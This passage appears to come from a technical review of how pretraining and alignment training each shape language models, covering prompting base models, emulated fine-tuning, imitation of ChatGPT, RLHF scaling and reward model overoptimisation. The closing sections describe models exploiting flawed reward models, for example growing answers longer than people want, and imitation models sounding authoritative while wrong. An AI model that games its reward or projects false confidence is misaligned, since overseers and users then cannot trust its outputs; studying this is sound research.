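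A more direct test is to leave the base model unchanged and give it a better prompt. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt with general instructions and three example answers, then had AI judges score the results from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and clarity. The prompt raised the average score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 2.90 to 4.33, close to the aligned version's 4.47. With two stronger base models, Mistral 7B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the prompted model scored slightly higher than the aligned one. These scores reflect style as well as substance, because Lin and colleagues wrote the example answers in ChatGPT's polite, well-organised style and one of the six scores was for being engaging. They still recommended fine-tuning for tasks such as coding and mathematics.

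The result held up less well with other models. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested the same prompt on MT-Bench, where an AI judge scores a model's answers to a question and a follow-up.

| Base model | First answer, prompted | First answer, aligned | Follow-up, prompted | Follow-up, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
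| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The prompt beat alignment training only on first answers, and only for two models that Lin's team had already tested. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4, first-answer scores rose by 1.6 points for the aligned models and by less than 0.4 for the prompted ones. A prompt was a decent substitute for the alignment training of 2023, but it fell behind as developers improved both pretraining and alignment training. The prompted models were weak on follow-ups partly because the examples in the prompt had only one turn each. Two-turn examples raised the follow-up score of Llama 3.1 8B from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the aligned version's 7.73.

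Even the prompt mattered less than it seemed to. Zhao and colleagues found that Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples, compared with 7.00 with the prompt, as long as it always chose the most likely token and received a penalty for repetition. Random sampling made the base model much worse but hardly affected the aligned one. So alignment training works partly by making good answers likely enough that a model gives them reliably.

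### Answers without instructions

Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on only the answers from the LIMA dataset, leaving the instructions blank. This training could teach the model what good answers look like, but not which answer belongs to which request. On AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length, the model won 43.3% of comparisons with a version trained on both instructions and answers, while the base model won 2.4%.

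The base model evidently already associated instructions with their answers. Researchers gave it an instruction and compared the probability of the right answer with that of a good answer to a different instruction. The right answer was more likely 80.4% of the time before instruction tuning and 77.4% after. A base model can therefore rank the right answer above answers to other instructions and still not follow instructions, because it gives other text, such as another question, a higher probability than any of these answers.

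Training on an unrelated task also worked to some extent. A model fine-tuned only on poems won 22.9% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned model, and wrote ordinary prose when asked how the US states got their names. Training on chess games didn't help, and the model answered almost every request with chess moves. With no training at all, the base model won 24.4% of comparisons when three handwritten rules made it more likely to stop as its answer grew longer, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words. These win rates are all against a small model trained on about a thousand examples, so they show how easily a base model starts to follow instructions but don't measure how well it can learn to follow them.

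### What a few examples leave out

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, object that chatbot answers are the easiest case for the hypothesis. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasing amounts of data for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps of reasoning. Scores rose roughly as a power law,

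P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is the score, D is the number of examples and b is a constant that depends on the model and task. If b is 5, for example, each doubling of the data raises the score by about 15%, though this has to stop before 100%. The pattern was less regular for instruction following, which they measured with IFEval, than for mathematics or coding.

They then examined the wrong answers. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning mistakes kept decreasing with more data.

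Their comparison of two kinds of training data also shows that a model can have a high win rate while getting fewer answers right. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The LIMA version got 14.7% of GSM8K's test problems right, and the GSM8K version got 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged the same answers, it preferred the LIMA version's on 84.4% of the problems.

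Post-training can also teach a model something that helps it use facts it has never seen. One test used 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended, with questions that required combining each event with another fact. With the event in its prompt, the base model got 34% right, and after training on older multi-step questions it got 71% right. Whether this is a new ability or better access to an old one is debatable, because the hypothesis includes no definition of "capabilities".

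### Measuring what is missing

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition that avoids the word. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ, they ask how short a program can be and still reach the target with the model's help:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, using θ, ≥ δ }

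Under this hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one if the program can use a pretrained model. The program's length includes everything added to the model, such as the prompt, compressed training examples or parameter changes. LIMA's small dataset and Lin's short prompt are then two ways of finding a short program. Nobody can calculate the minimum length, so every measured length is an upper bound on it.

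A program of only 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model on GSM8K to 72.2%. Without such a program, the best of the three base models in the experiment reached 29.6%. A program of about 150 kilobytes brought Olmo to 78.4%, and much longer ones hardly improved on that. This pattern explains much of the disagreement with Raghavendra and colleagues, because a few examples can bring out most of a model's performance on a task, while the last few points may take far more.

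In experiments with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, pretraining made a high score on IFEval possible, and post-training reduced the size of the program needed to reach it. Starting from random parameters, no program scored above 26.6%, which probably reflects constraints that are easy to meet by accident, such as using no commas. Starting from the pretrained model, the best program scored 68.5% and needed about 3 megabytes. After post-training, programs larger than about a kilobyte scored little better. Post-training also raised the best score in some cases, from 49.6% to 70.5% for the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3. But the developers of both models had included training data for these tests in post-training, which could explain part of the improvement.

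The pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo needed about five times as much added information to reach its best score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, as on GSM8K, which tests mathematics. This counts against the view that instruction following is mostly style and mathematics is the deeper skill. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reaches the more familiar conclusion that superficial changes are enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language but leave a gap in mathematics and truthfulness. It defines superficial knowledge as what a model can gain from changes to its output layer alone. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that such changes gave neither short programs nor high scores, and saw no reason to limit the term "superficial" to them.

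A short program can still take a lot of work to find. A 545-byte program, for example, may be the result of many trials on a large dataset. Program length therefore shows how little information the model lacked, but not how much labour or compute a developer must budget to supply it.

### Coverage

Reinforcement learning also needs some of the base model's sampled responses to be good, because otherwise it has nothing to reward. If the model gives a good response to some request once in 1,000 attempts, eight attempts have less than a 1% chance of including one.

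Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make this precise. Let p(y|x) be the probability of response y to prompt x in a reference distribution that contains good responses, and let q(y|x) be the pretrained model's probability for the same response. Their coverage profile is

Cov(N) = Pr[ p(y|x) / q(y|x) ≥ N ]

with y drawn from the reference distribution. It is the share of reference responses that the model makes at least N times too unlikely, so a lower number means better coverage. They prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, in which a model gives N responses and a scorer picks the best. For reinforcement learning the link is less well understood, though some form of coverage seems to be necessary.

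Lower pretraining loss doesn't guarantee better coverage, because the loss is an average and coverage depends on the worst cases. Suppose model A gives every good response half the probability it should have, and the rest to nonsense. Its loss is log 2, or 0.69, above the minimum. Model B is perfect on 95% of prompts, but on the other 5% it gives every good response 1/10,000 of the probability it should have. Its loss is only 0.05 × log 10,000, or 0.46, above the minimum. With 100 attempts per prompt, model A will almost always produce a good response, while model B will almost always fail on that 5% of prompts. Model A is therefore the better starting point for reinforcement learning, despite its higher loss.

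The loss limits how bad coverage can be. If the excess loss over whole responses is K, then Cov(N) is at most K / log(N/e). For model B and N = 100, the limit is 13% and the true value is 5%. The limit becomes useless for long responses, because the excess loss adds up over the tokens. Chen and colleagues prove that next-token prediction still tends to produce good coverage, and that coverage can improve faster than the loss does. In their experiment on a graph reasoning task, the loss fell steadily during training while coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage also predicted success better than the loss did when the model had many attempts.

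Nobody has shown this for instruction following, where coverage is hard to measure because the true distribution of good responses is unknown. But GPT-3 answered one question about code roughly half the time, so its coverage was probably good for simple requests. SFT can also help where coverage is poor, because a contractor can write an answer that the base model would almost never produce.

### Instructions and preferences in pretraining

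All of these experiments assume that the base model hasn't already had alignment training, which is increasingly doubtful. Hewitt and colleagues noted in 2024 that adding instruction data to pretraining was becoming common and they couldn't rule it out for Llama 2. They therefore repeated their tests on an early OLMo model, whose developers hadn't deliberately included instruction data. Training on answers alone worked just as well, with a win rate of 43.7%. But even when developers don't add instruction data, ordinary web text is full of questions followed by answers, and LIMA took 400 of its 1,000 examples from one such source, Stack Exchange.

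Human preferences can enter pretraining too. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment with models of 124 million parameters, trained on 3.3 billion tokens. In the method that worked best, an automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model still learned from the bad text, but it started from the "good" marker when generating. This cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Adding the markers only late in training was less effective. The score for leaked personal information was 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with markers in the last half and 0.0023 in the last tenth. The models were tiny, and none of the tasks involved following instructions.

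More recent work suggests that the data can come later. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests how synthetic text about AI affects model behaviour when it is added throughout pretraining, during the last 9% or during the last 1%. Adding it late had a larger effect on base models. After post-training, it was less clear which timing had the larger effect. Models showed misaligned behaviour in 13.2% of cases when the text was added throughout and 15.2% when it was added at the very end.

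This makes pretraining compute and alignment compute hard to separate. Training on a token of instruction data takes 6N operations whether it happens in the last 1% of pretraining or the first step of post-training, but one developer will report it as pretraining and another as alignment training. A developer who moves such data earlier will seem to use less compute on alignment. The compute-equivalent gain from the remaining alignment training will also seem smaller, because the base model already follows instructions. Korbak's models are an extreme case, since every token in the run served both purposes. Scoring the text takes additional compute, about a third as much as training if the scorer is as large as the model, and about 0.3% as much if the model is 100 times larger than the scorer.

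It would be more informative to count ordinary text, written answers and human judgements separately, whichever training stage they appear in. For InstructGPT, the ordinary text used during RLHF would then count as pretraining, and alignment training would fall from 1.8% to about 0.4% of GPT-3's pretraining compute.

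## What improves when only one of the two stages is scaled?

When a company releases a chatbot in two sizes, the larger one usually differs in both stages, because the company pretrained a bigger model and then tuned it. If the larger chatbot gets more facts right or follows requests better, nobody can tell from the comparison which stage caused the improvement. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to scale one stage while holding the other fixed.

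### Borrowing a small model's tuning

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, introduced emulated fine-tuning, which estimates how a large base model would behave with a small model's tuning. Like DPO, it starts from the exact solution to the RLHF objective, π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). Any tuned model π can be written in this form, because

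π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] )

holds for any tuned model and its base. The log ratio takes the place of r / β. A tuned model's log probability is therefore the sum of the base model's log probability and the change that tuning made to it, and these two parts can come from models of different sizes. With L for the large model and S for the small one, the emulated model is

log π̃(y|x) = log π₀ᴸ(y|x) + [log πˢ(y|x) − log π₀ˢ(y|x)] − log Z(x)

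where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Mitchell and colleagues call this up-scaling. Down-scaling is the reverse: it adds the change from tuning the large model to the small base model.

This version of their example uses invented numbers. A user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, the reply so far is "Yo-Yo Ma was born in", and only three words can come next.

| Next word | Small base | Small tuned | Ratio, tuned to base | Large base | Large base × ratio | Emulated model |
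|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 0.36 | 0.648 | 0.77 |
| Beijing | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 0.04 | 0.072 | 0.09 |
| 1955 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.120 | 0.14 |

Tuning has trained the small model to answer with a place, but the model can't identify the right city. The large base model gives Paris a much higher probability than Beijing, but gives the year an even higher one. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by the small model's ratios, then dividing the products by their sum of 0.84, makes Paris the most likely answer by a clear margin.

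### Factuality and helpfulness

Mitchell and colleagues tried this on three families of open models. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters and Falcon models with 7 and 180 billion. For Llama 1, they combined base models of 7 and 65 billion parameters with the tuning of Vicuna models of 7 and 33 billion, which other researchers had trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT. The models answered 256 mostly everyday requests from Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dialogues and 256 questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each answer and rated its helpfulness by estimating the probability that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied.

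Both scores are scaled so that the small tuned model gets 0 and the large tuned model gets 1. On average, up-scaling recovered nearly 70% of the gain in factuality and a smaller share of the gain in helpfulness. Down-scaling improved helpfulness more than factuality. Up-scaling left most words almost unchanged. In an answer about the calories in a cup of chopped cauliflower, the number of calories was one of the few places where it made a large difference.

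In the helpfulness result, scaling up fine-tuning means tuning a larger model, not collecting more demonstrations or comparisons. A developer has to pretrain that larger model first, so the result shouldn't be read as advice to spend more on alignment training.

This method also doesn't fully separate the two stages. If tuning changed every word's probability by the same ratio at both sizes, up-scaling would exactly reproduce the large tuned model, and down-scaling would reproduce the small one. The results fell in between, so tuning must change large models differently from small ones. Some of that difference probably depends on what the large model learned in pretraining.

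The calculation is also approximate. Computing Z(x) would take too much computation, so the researchers normalised the probabilities one token at a time, which ignores what might follow each token. The formula can also raise the probability of rare words too far, because the large base model may give one of them many times the probability that the small base model does. When the researchers switched off the formula's adjustment for the least likely words, Llama 2's errors per answer went from 0.300 to between 0.289 and 0.352, depending on the cutoff, so it isn't clear that this helped.

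GPT-4's error counts are uncertain too. On 100 answers from another Falcon model, GPT-4 and crowdworkers agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any error. The researchers checked 30 of the disagreements carefully and found GPT-4 right in 77% of them. If that rate holds for all the disagreements, GPT-4 misjudged at least 9% of the answers and the crowdworkers at least 30%.

### The same arithmetic on tests with known answers

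*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) used the same formula with Llama 2 and compared the result with models that Meta had actually tuned. AlpacaFarm is a set of open-ended instructions, and GSM8K is the set of school mathematics problems. All figures are percentages.

| Model | AlpacaFarm win rate | GSM8K | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | TruthfulQA, true and informative |
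|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, tuned | 82.5 | 23.0 | 55.9 | 81.3 |
| 70B, base | 3.7 | 9.6 | 42.3 | 53.9 |
| 70B, with the 7B model's tuning | 88.0 | 32.0 | 59.2 | 85.1 |
| 70B, tuned | 90.4 | 51.8 | 68.3 | 79.6 |

The tuned 7-billion-parameter model beat the 70-billion-parameter base model on every test, much as the small InstructGPT beat GPT-3. The prompts contained no worked examples because Llama 2 Chat handled them badly. Leaving them out put the base models at a disadvantage, and their low GSM8K scores are partly due to answers that never attempted the problem.

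Liu and colleagues report that the borrowed tuning closed 88% of the gap between the 70-billion-parameter base model and its tuned version, but the small tuned model alone had already covered much of that gap. On Mitchell and colleagues' scale, which starts from the small tuned model, the larger base recovered 70% of the gain in win rate, but only 31% of the gain on GSM8K and 27% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. These results fit poorly with the idea that a larger base model mainly adds correct facts and larger-scale tuning mainly adds helpfulness. One reason may be that the 70-billion-parameter model learned some mathematics during its own tuning that the 7-billion-parameter model's tuning could not supply.

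However, borrowed tuning produced more truthful open-ended answers than real tuning. With borrowed tuning, 92.3% of the 70-billion-parameter model's answers were true, compared with 85.8% after real tuning. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's parameters can damage some of its knowledge, and borrowed tuning leaves them unchanged.

They also tested code, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that Meta had trained further on large amounts of code. It solved 68.9% of the problems in one benchmark within ten attempts. Adding the changes from its code training to the 70-billion-parameter base raised the score only to 70.7%, whereas the 70-billion-parameter model with its own code training solved 89.2%. The formula therefore missed nearly all of the improvement from using a larger model.

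The original formula requires both models to use the same vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by working with bytes instead of tokens. In one experiment, combining an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model with the tuning from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, made by a different developer, consistently gave better results than either the Llama base model or the tuned OLMo model alone. So at least part of what models learn in alignment training can transfer between unrelated models.

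### More tuning data or a larger base model

A more direct experiment is to fine-tune one base model on increasing amounts of data, then hold the data fixed and change the base model. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) did both in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. At the time, several open-source projects had trained small models on ChatGPT's answers and announced that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. The researchers collected about 90,000 examples of ChatGPT's output that people had shared online, and used up to 150 million tokens of it to fine-tune GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two sizes of LLaMA (7 and 13 billion).

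The base models often failed to follow instructions, while the fine-tuned models stayed on task. About 70 crowdworkers compared the best fine-tuned model with ChatGPT on 255 prompts and rated around 70% of its answers as equal or better. This rating stopped improving early as the researchers added fine-tuning data, but it kept rising with the size of the base model.

Accuracy did not improve, however. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20% before fine-tuning and 15% after it, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. More imitation data brought little or no improvement on tests of general knowledge and coding, and sometimes lowered the scores, while larger base models steadily did better.

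The crowdworkers were impressed because the models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base LLaMA also used one 13% of the time. The model trained on the most imitation data did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. GPT-4 judged 57% of the base model's answers to have an authoritative tone, and 98% of the imitation model's. Asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but nearly everything in its answer was wrong. Crowdworkers without the relevant expertise could easily miss this, just as those in Hosking and colleagues' study missed most of the errors in confident answers. The researchers had also removed coding prompts from the human test because crowdworkers could not review them reliably, so the raters never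 saw one of the areas where imitation had failed.

Imitation worked much better when the training data targeted a narrow task. Training on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in Natural Questions raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score on that benchmark from 20% to 27%, closing more than half of the gap to ChatGPT. The revised version of *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) adds a test on news summaries, where even the broad data helped somewhat. Overlap with reference summaries rose from 27.3 for the base model to 30.7 after broad imitation and 33.6 after imitation of summaries alone. The revision also softens the original conclusion, describing imitation as useful for teaching models to follow instructions and avoid toxic language.

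Gudibande and colleagues conclude that open-source developers would gain most from building better base models. Their evidence supports this for knowledge and coding, but the recommendation doesn't account for how much more compute pretraining takes. Meta pretrained both LLaMA models on about a trillion tokens, so by the 6ND formula, going from 7 to 13 billion parameters took roughly 420 petaflop/s-days of extra compute. Fine-tuning the larger model on all 150 million tokens took about 0.14 petaflop/s-days, roughly 3,000 times less. The models compared also differ in more than size, since GPT-2 is older and OpenAI trained it on different text. All the fine-tuning was supervised, so the flat ratings don't show what training on human comparisons or with reinforcement learning would have added.

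### More pretraining text for the same model

A developer can also scale pretraining by training the same model on more text. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which results after supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset depended more on model size than on the amount of pretraining text.

Extra text can still change a model a lot when it covers a subject the model has seen little of. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of eight Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on German medical text. The models had already had alignment training, which further pretraining tends to wear away, so the researchers tried to preserve it by blending each newly trained model's parameters with the original's. They then measured the accuracy of 18 versions of each model,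 saved at different points in training, on multiple-choice medical questions. To measure preference, they had GPT-5-mini compare each version's answers to 216 medical prompts with the original model's.

The preference score reached 90% of its total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, and accuracy after 3.5 billion. Both curves levelled off clearly in only six models, and the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). Separate scores for different qualities are consistent with this difference. Helpfulness, clarity and engagement stopped improving early, while factuality rose until the end of training.

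So the early gains in preference were mostly stylistic, even though the researchers had added only pretraining text. A rise in win rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that alignment training has improved, and pretraining can teach style as well as knowledge. A developer who stopped pretraining when the win rate levelled off would have had a model that sounded like a German doctor but hadn't yet learned all the medicine the text could teach it.

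### Thousands of models at once

Experiments like these each cover a handful of models. Zhang and colleagues instead estimated the limits of post-trained performance from scores for about 5,000 existing models and their own tests of more than 2,000 others, released between 2022 and 2026. Base models were close to these limits on MMLU-Pro but well below them on IFEval and hard mathematics. On the other three tests, as on MMLU-Pro, post-training produced much smaller gains.

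At 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times GPT-3's pretraining compute, the estimated attainable scores are 82.8% on IFEval, 56.3% on MMLU-Pro and 53.9% on the hardest level of MATH. These limits rose fairly steadily with compute, but base models' own scores did not, so how well a base model follows instructions before tuning is a weak guide for developers choosing between base models.

Model size also matters more for knowledge than for mathematics. Among models with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% to 94% over the period. On MMLU-Pro it rose only from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead.

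Post-training does not explain that whole rise in mathematics. The estimate holds the number of parameters fixed but lets pretraining vary, and over those years developers trained small models on far more, better-chosen text. Some developers may also have trained on problems very similar to the test. One model with "Benchmaxx" in its name, built on a 1-billion-parameter Llama, scored 48% on hard mathematics, while the next best model built on the same base scored 8%. Zhang and colleagues use the 98th percentile instead of the maximum to limit the influence of such cases.

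The gap between base models and the limit overstates the gain a developer should expect from tuning a base model once. The limit reflects the best of many attempts at post-training, often by different teams, while each base model counts once. This bias is unlikely to explain the contrast between IFEval and MMLU-Pro, because the same selection applies to both benchmarks.

### Model size or training algorithm

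In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared about 240 training runs under matched conditions and ranked developers' choices by how much they changed the result. Model size changed it by about 50 percentage points, the general type of training by about 10, and generating new answers during training instead of using a fixed set by about 9. The choice of loss function, the subject of dozens of papers, changed it by about 1.

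These figures are percentages of problems solved on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The starting models were the Instruct versions of Qwen 2.5, which their developer, Alibaba, had already put through alignment training. SimPO, in the table below, is a variant of DPO that adjusts for length and omits the comparison to a starting model. The last row shows reinforcement learning on freshly generated answers, which Li ran only at the two smaller sizes.

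| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

The 50 points match the rise in DPO's score from the smallest model to the largest. But the starting models already differed by 56 points before Li's training, and that difference includes the effects of Alibaba's post-training as well as its pretraining. Gaining the 50 points is also far more expensive than Li's training, because it means pretraining a model 14 times larger. All 240 of Li's runs together cost about $705 in computing.

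The figure of 1 point for the loss function is less certain than it looks. Li trained 20 variants of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, five times each, and none was significantly better than the original. Results for the same method typically varied by about two points between runs, and Li applied a strict threshold because of the many comparisons. A variant would therefore have needed a lead of around six points to count as significant, and the best one led by 4.1. SimPO was 11.5 points worse than DPO in this test but was the best method at 7 billion parameters, where the methods differed by up to 9.4 points.

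Much of this variation comes from answer format. The 3-billion-parameter starting model solved 62.9% of the problems under a looser check that accepts other formats, but only 10.7% under the strict check used in the table. At 7 billion parameters, the looser check raises the score for supervised fine-tuning by 3.9 points and lowers SimPO's by 4.9, leaving both at about 80% to 81%. Li did not test instruction following, but putting an answer in the expected format is a small example of it. By that measure, the choice of algorithm made a difference of about nine points at 7 billion parameters, even though the two methods were about equally good at the mathematics.

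## Do bigger and longer-trained models gain more from alignment training?

Larger base models usually score higher after alignment training, but they don't necessarily gain more from it. If the gain grows with model size, a developer should increase spending on pretraining and alignment training together, because each increase in pretraining makes alignment training more valuable. If the gain shrinks, a developer with a very large model has less reason to add alignment training. Researchers have found both patterns, and they also disagree about whether models pretrained on more text gain more.

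### Small models lost ability and large ones gained it

Early evidence suggested that larger models gain more from alignment training. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, found this for modest alignment methods. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) applied RLHF to models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters and averaged their accuracy over seven standard tests. Without worked examples in the prompts, RLHF lowered the accuracy of the small models and raised that of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. With worked examples, the two large models did about as well as they had before RLHF.

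Size alone does not remove the alignment tax. Without the pretraining mix, RLHF lowered the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3's score on the HellaSwag test, but Anthropic's two large models improved on it.

The small models also had a disadvantage unrelated to their ability, because almost all of the human comparisons were between responses from 52-billion-parameter models and the reward model had therefore learned little about the text small models write. Bai and colleagues suspect that this mismatch is why training the small models was often unstable. Crowdworkers still rated models more than 50 times smaller than the largest as better after RLHF than before.

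### Larger models gained fewer points

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found the opposite trend in later and mostly larger models. They trained more than 20 models, using language models and reward models with 9, 32 and about 200 billion parameters. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, RLHF raised the average score on MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench (a set of programming problems) by 4.4 points for the 9-billion-parameter model and by 1.9 points for the 200-billion-parameter model.

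Putting more resources into RLHF improved the 9-billion-parameter model only slightly. The table shows its average score on five tests of reasoning and knowledge, which was 50.7% before RLHF.

| Responses sampled per prompt | With 9B reward model | With 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.3% | 53.5% |
| 16 | 53.0% | 53.6% |

Sampling four times as many responses added 0.7 points with the small reward model and 0.1 with the large one. More prompts didn't help much either. In a run with more than 200,000 prompts, the reward kept rising, but test scores rose quickly at first and then levelled off.

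These results are only partly about human preferences, because the reward model learned from preferences for chat but from labels of right and wrong answers for mathematics and code. The test closest to instruction following is AlignBench, a Chinese chat test from which the researchers removed the mathematics and reasoning questions. There, the smaller reward model led to better results than the larger one, and scores fell noticeably when training used 16 responses per prompt. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model had fitted noise in people's preferences. They report how the gain changes with model size only for the reasoning tests, so their data don't show whether larger models also gain less in chat.

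### Possible reasons for the smaller gains

The gains also shrank with a 200-billion-parameter reward model, which counts against one possible reason, that a 32-billion-parameter reward model is too weak to judge a much larger model's answers. An earlier OpenAI experiment counts against another, that large models are better at exploiting a reward model's mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger model gained less, but its true quality peaked after training had changed it by almost the same amount, and the reward model overrated both models almost equally. The experiment had only two model sizes, so it can't rule out a trend across a wider range.

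Larger models also have fewer mistakes left to correct. Before RLHF, the 9-billion-parameter model in the *Does RLHF Scale?* experiments averaged 32.3% on the three reasoning tests, so its gain of 4.4 points removed 6.5% of its errors. The 200-billion-parameter model gained 1.9 points, and it would have had to start at about 71% for that gain to remove the same share of its errors. This seems too high for a 2024 model with only supervised fine-tuning, so having fewer mistakes to correct probably explains only part of the decline in gains.

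The type of reward may matter too. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model and Llama 4 Scout, a larger model from Meta, on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Scout outperformed the smaller model with one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute that the smaller model used, and the researchers expected Scout's scores to level off much higher. However, this result compares final scores, and the larger model could have scored higher while gaining fewer points from the training.

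The Anthropic results and the later ones may not conflict. The models that lost ability in 2022 were mostly smaller than the smallest model in the 2024 experiments. RLHF could harm very small models, help those with around 10 billion parameters the most, and help larger models less. No experiment has covered this whole range of sizes with the same data and tests.

### When more optimisation makes answers worse

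Whatever the model's size, a developer can't keep improving it by running RLHF for longer against the same reward model. Measuring how the true quality changes during a run would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and used 90% of the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and treated the large one's scores as the true reward.

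Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the model and its starting point, so that d grows as training changes the model. The true reward, set to zero at the start, followed the formula

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at

d* = e^(α/β − 1)

and the reward there is βd*. At about 2.7 times that distance, the whole gain has disappeared. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the reward peaks at 1.8 when d is 4.5, and is back to zero when d is 12.2. Larger reward models had about the same α but a lower β. Lowering β to 0.3 in this example moves the peak to d = 10.3 and raises it to 3.1.

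Part of the problem is random error in the scores. If a score is quality plus noise, favouring high scores also favours responses that scored well by luck. When the variance of quality is four times that of the noise, only four-fifths of a rise in the score reflects better quality. This slows improvement but can't reverse it. The researchers think the fall comes mostly from responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, RLHF would keep making answers longer, even past the length people prefer.

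In these experiments, a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the peak. New data did help: four times as many comparisons improved reward models substantially, while going through the same comparisons four times did not. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

A developer can also collect new comparisons as the model changes. If training covers the same total distance in k rounds, each with a new reward model, the formula predicts an extra reward of βd log k. In the first example, four rounds would more than double the reward at d = 4.5. That study did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. But Bai and colleagues updated their reward model about once a week with new human comparisons, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the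 resulting models.

Anthropic's team also found signs of over-optimisation with real human labels. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and ran RLHF against only one of the reward models. The two reward models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the language model scored higher on the reward model used in training than on the other.

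Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the same formula describes how win rates, as judged by GPT-4, change under DPO and similar methods. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extend the approach to include the amount of preference data. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and their law accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

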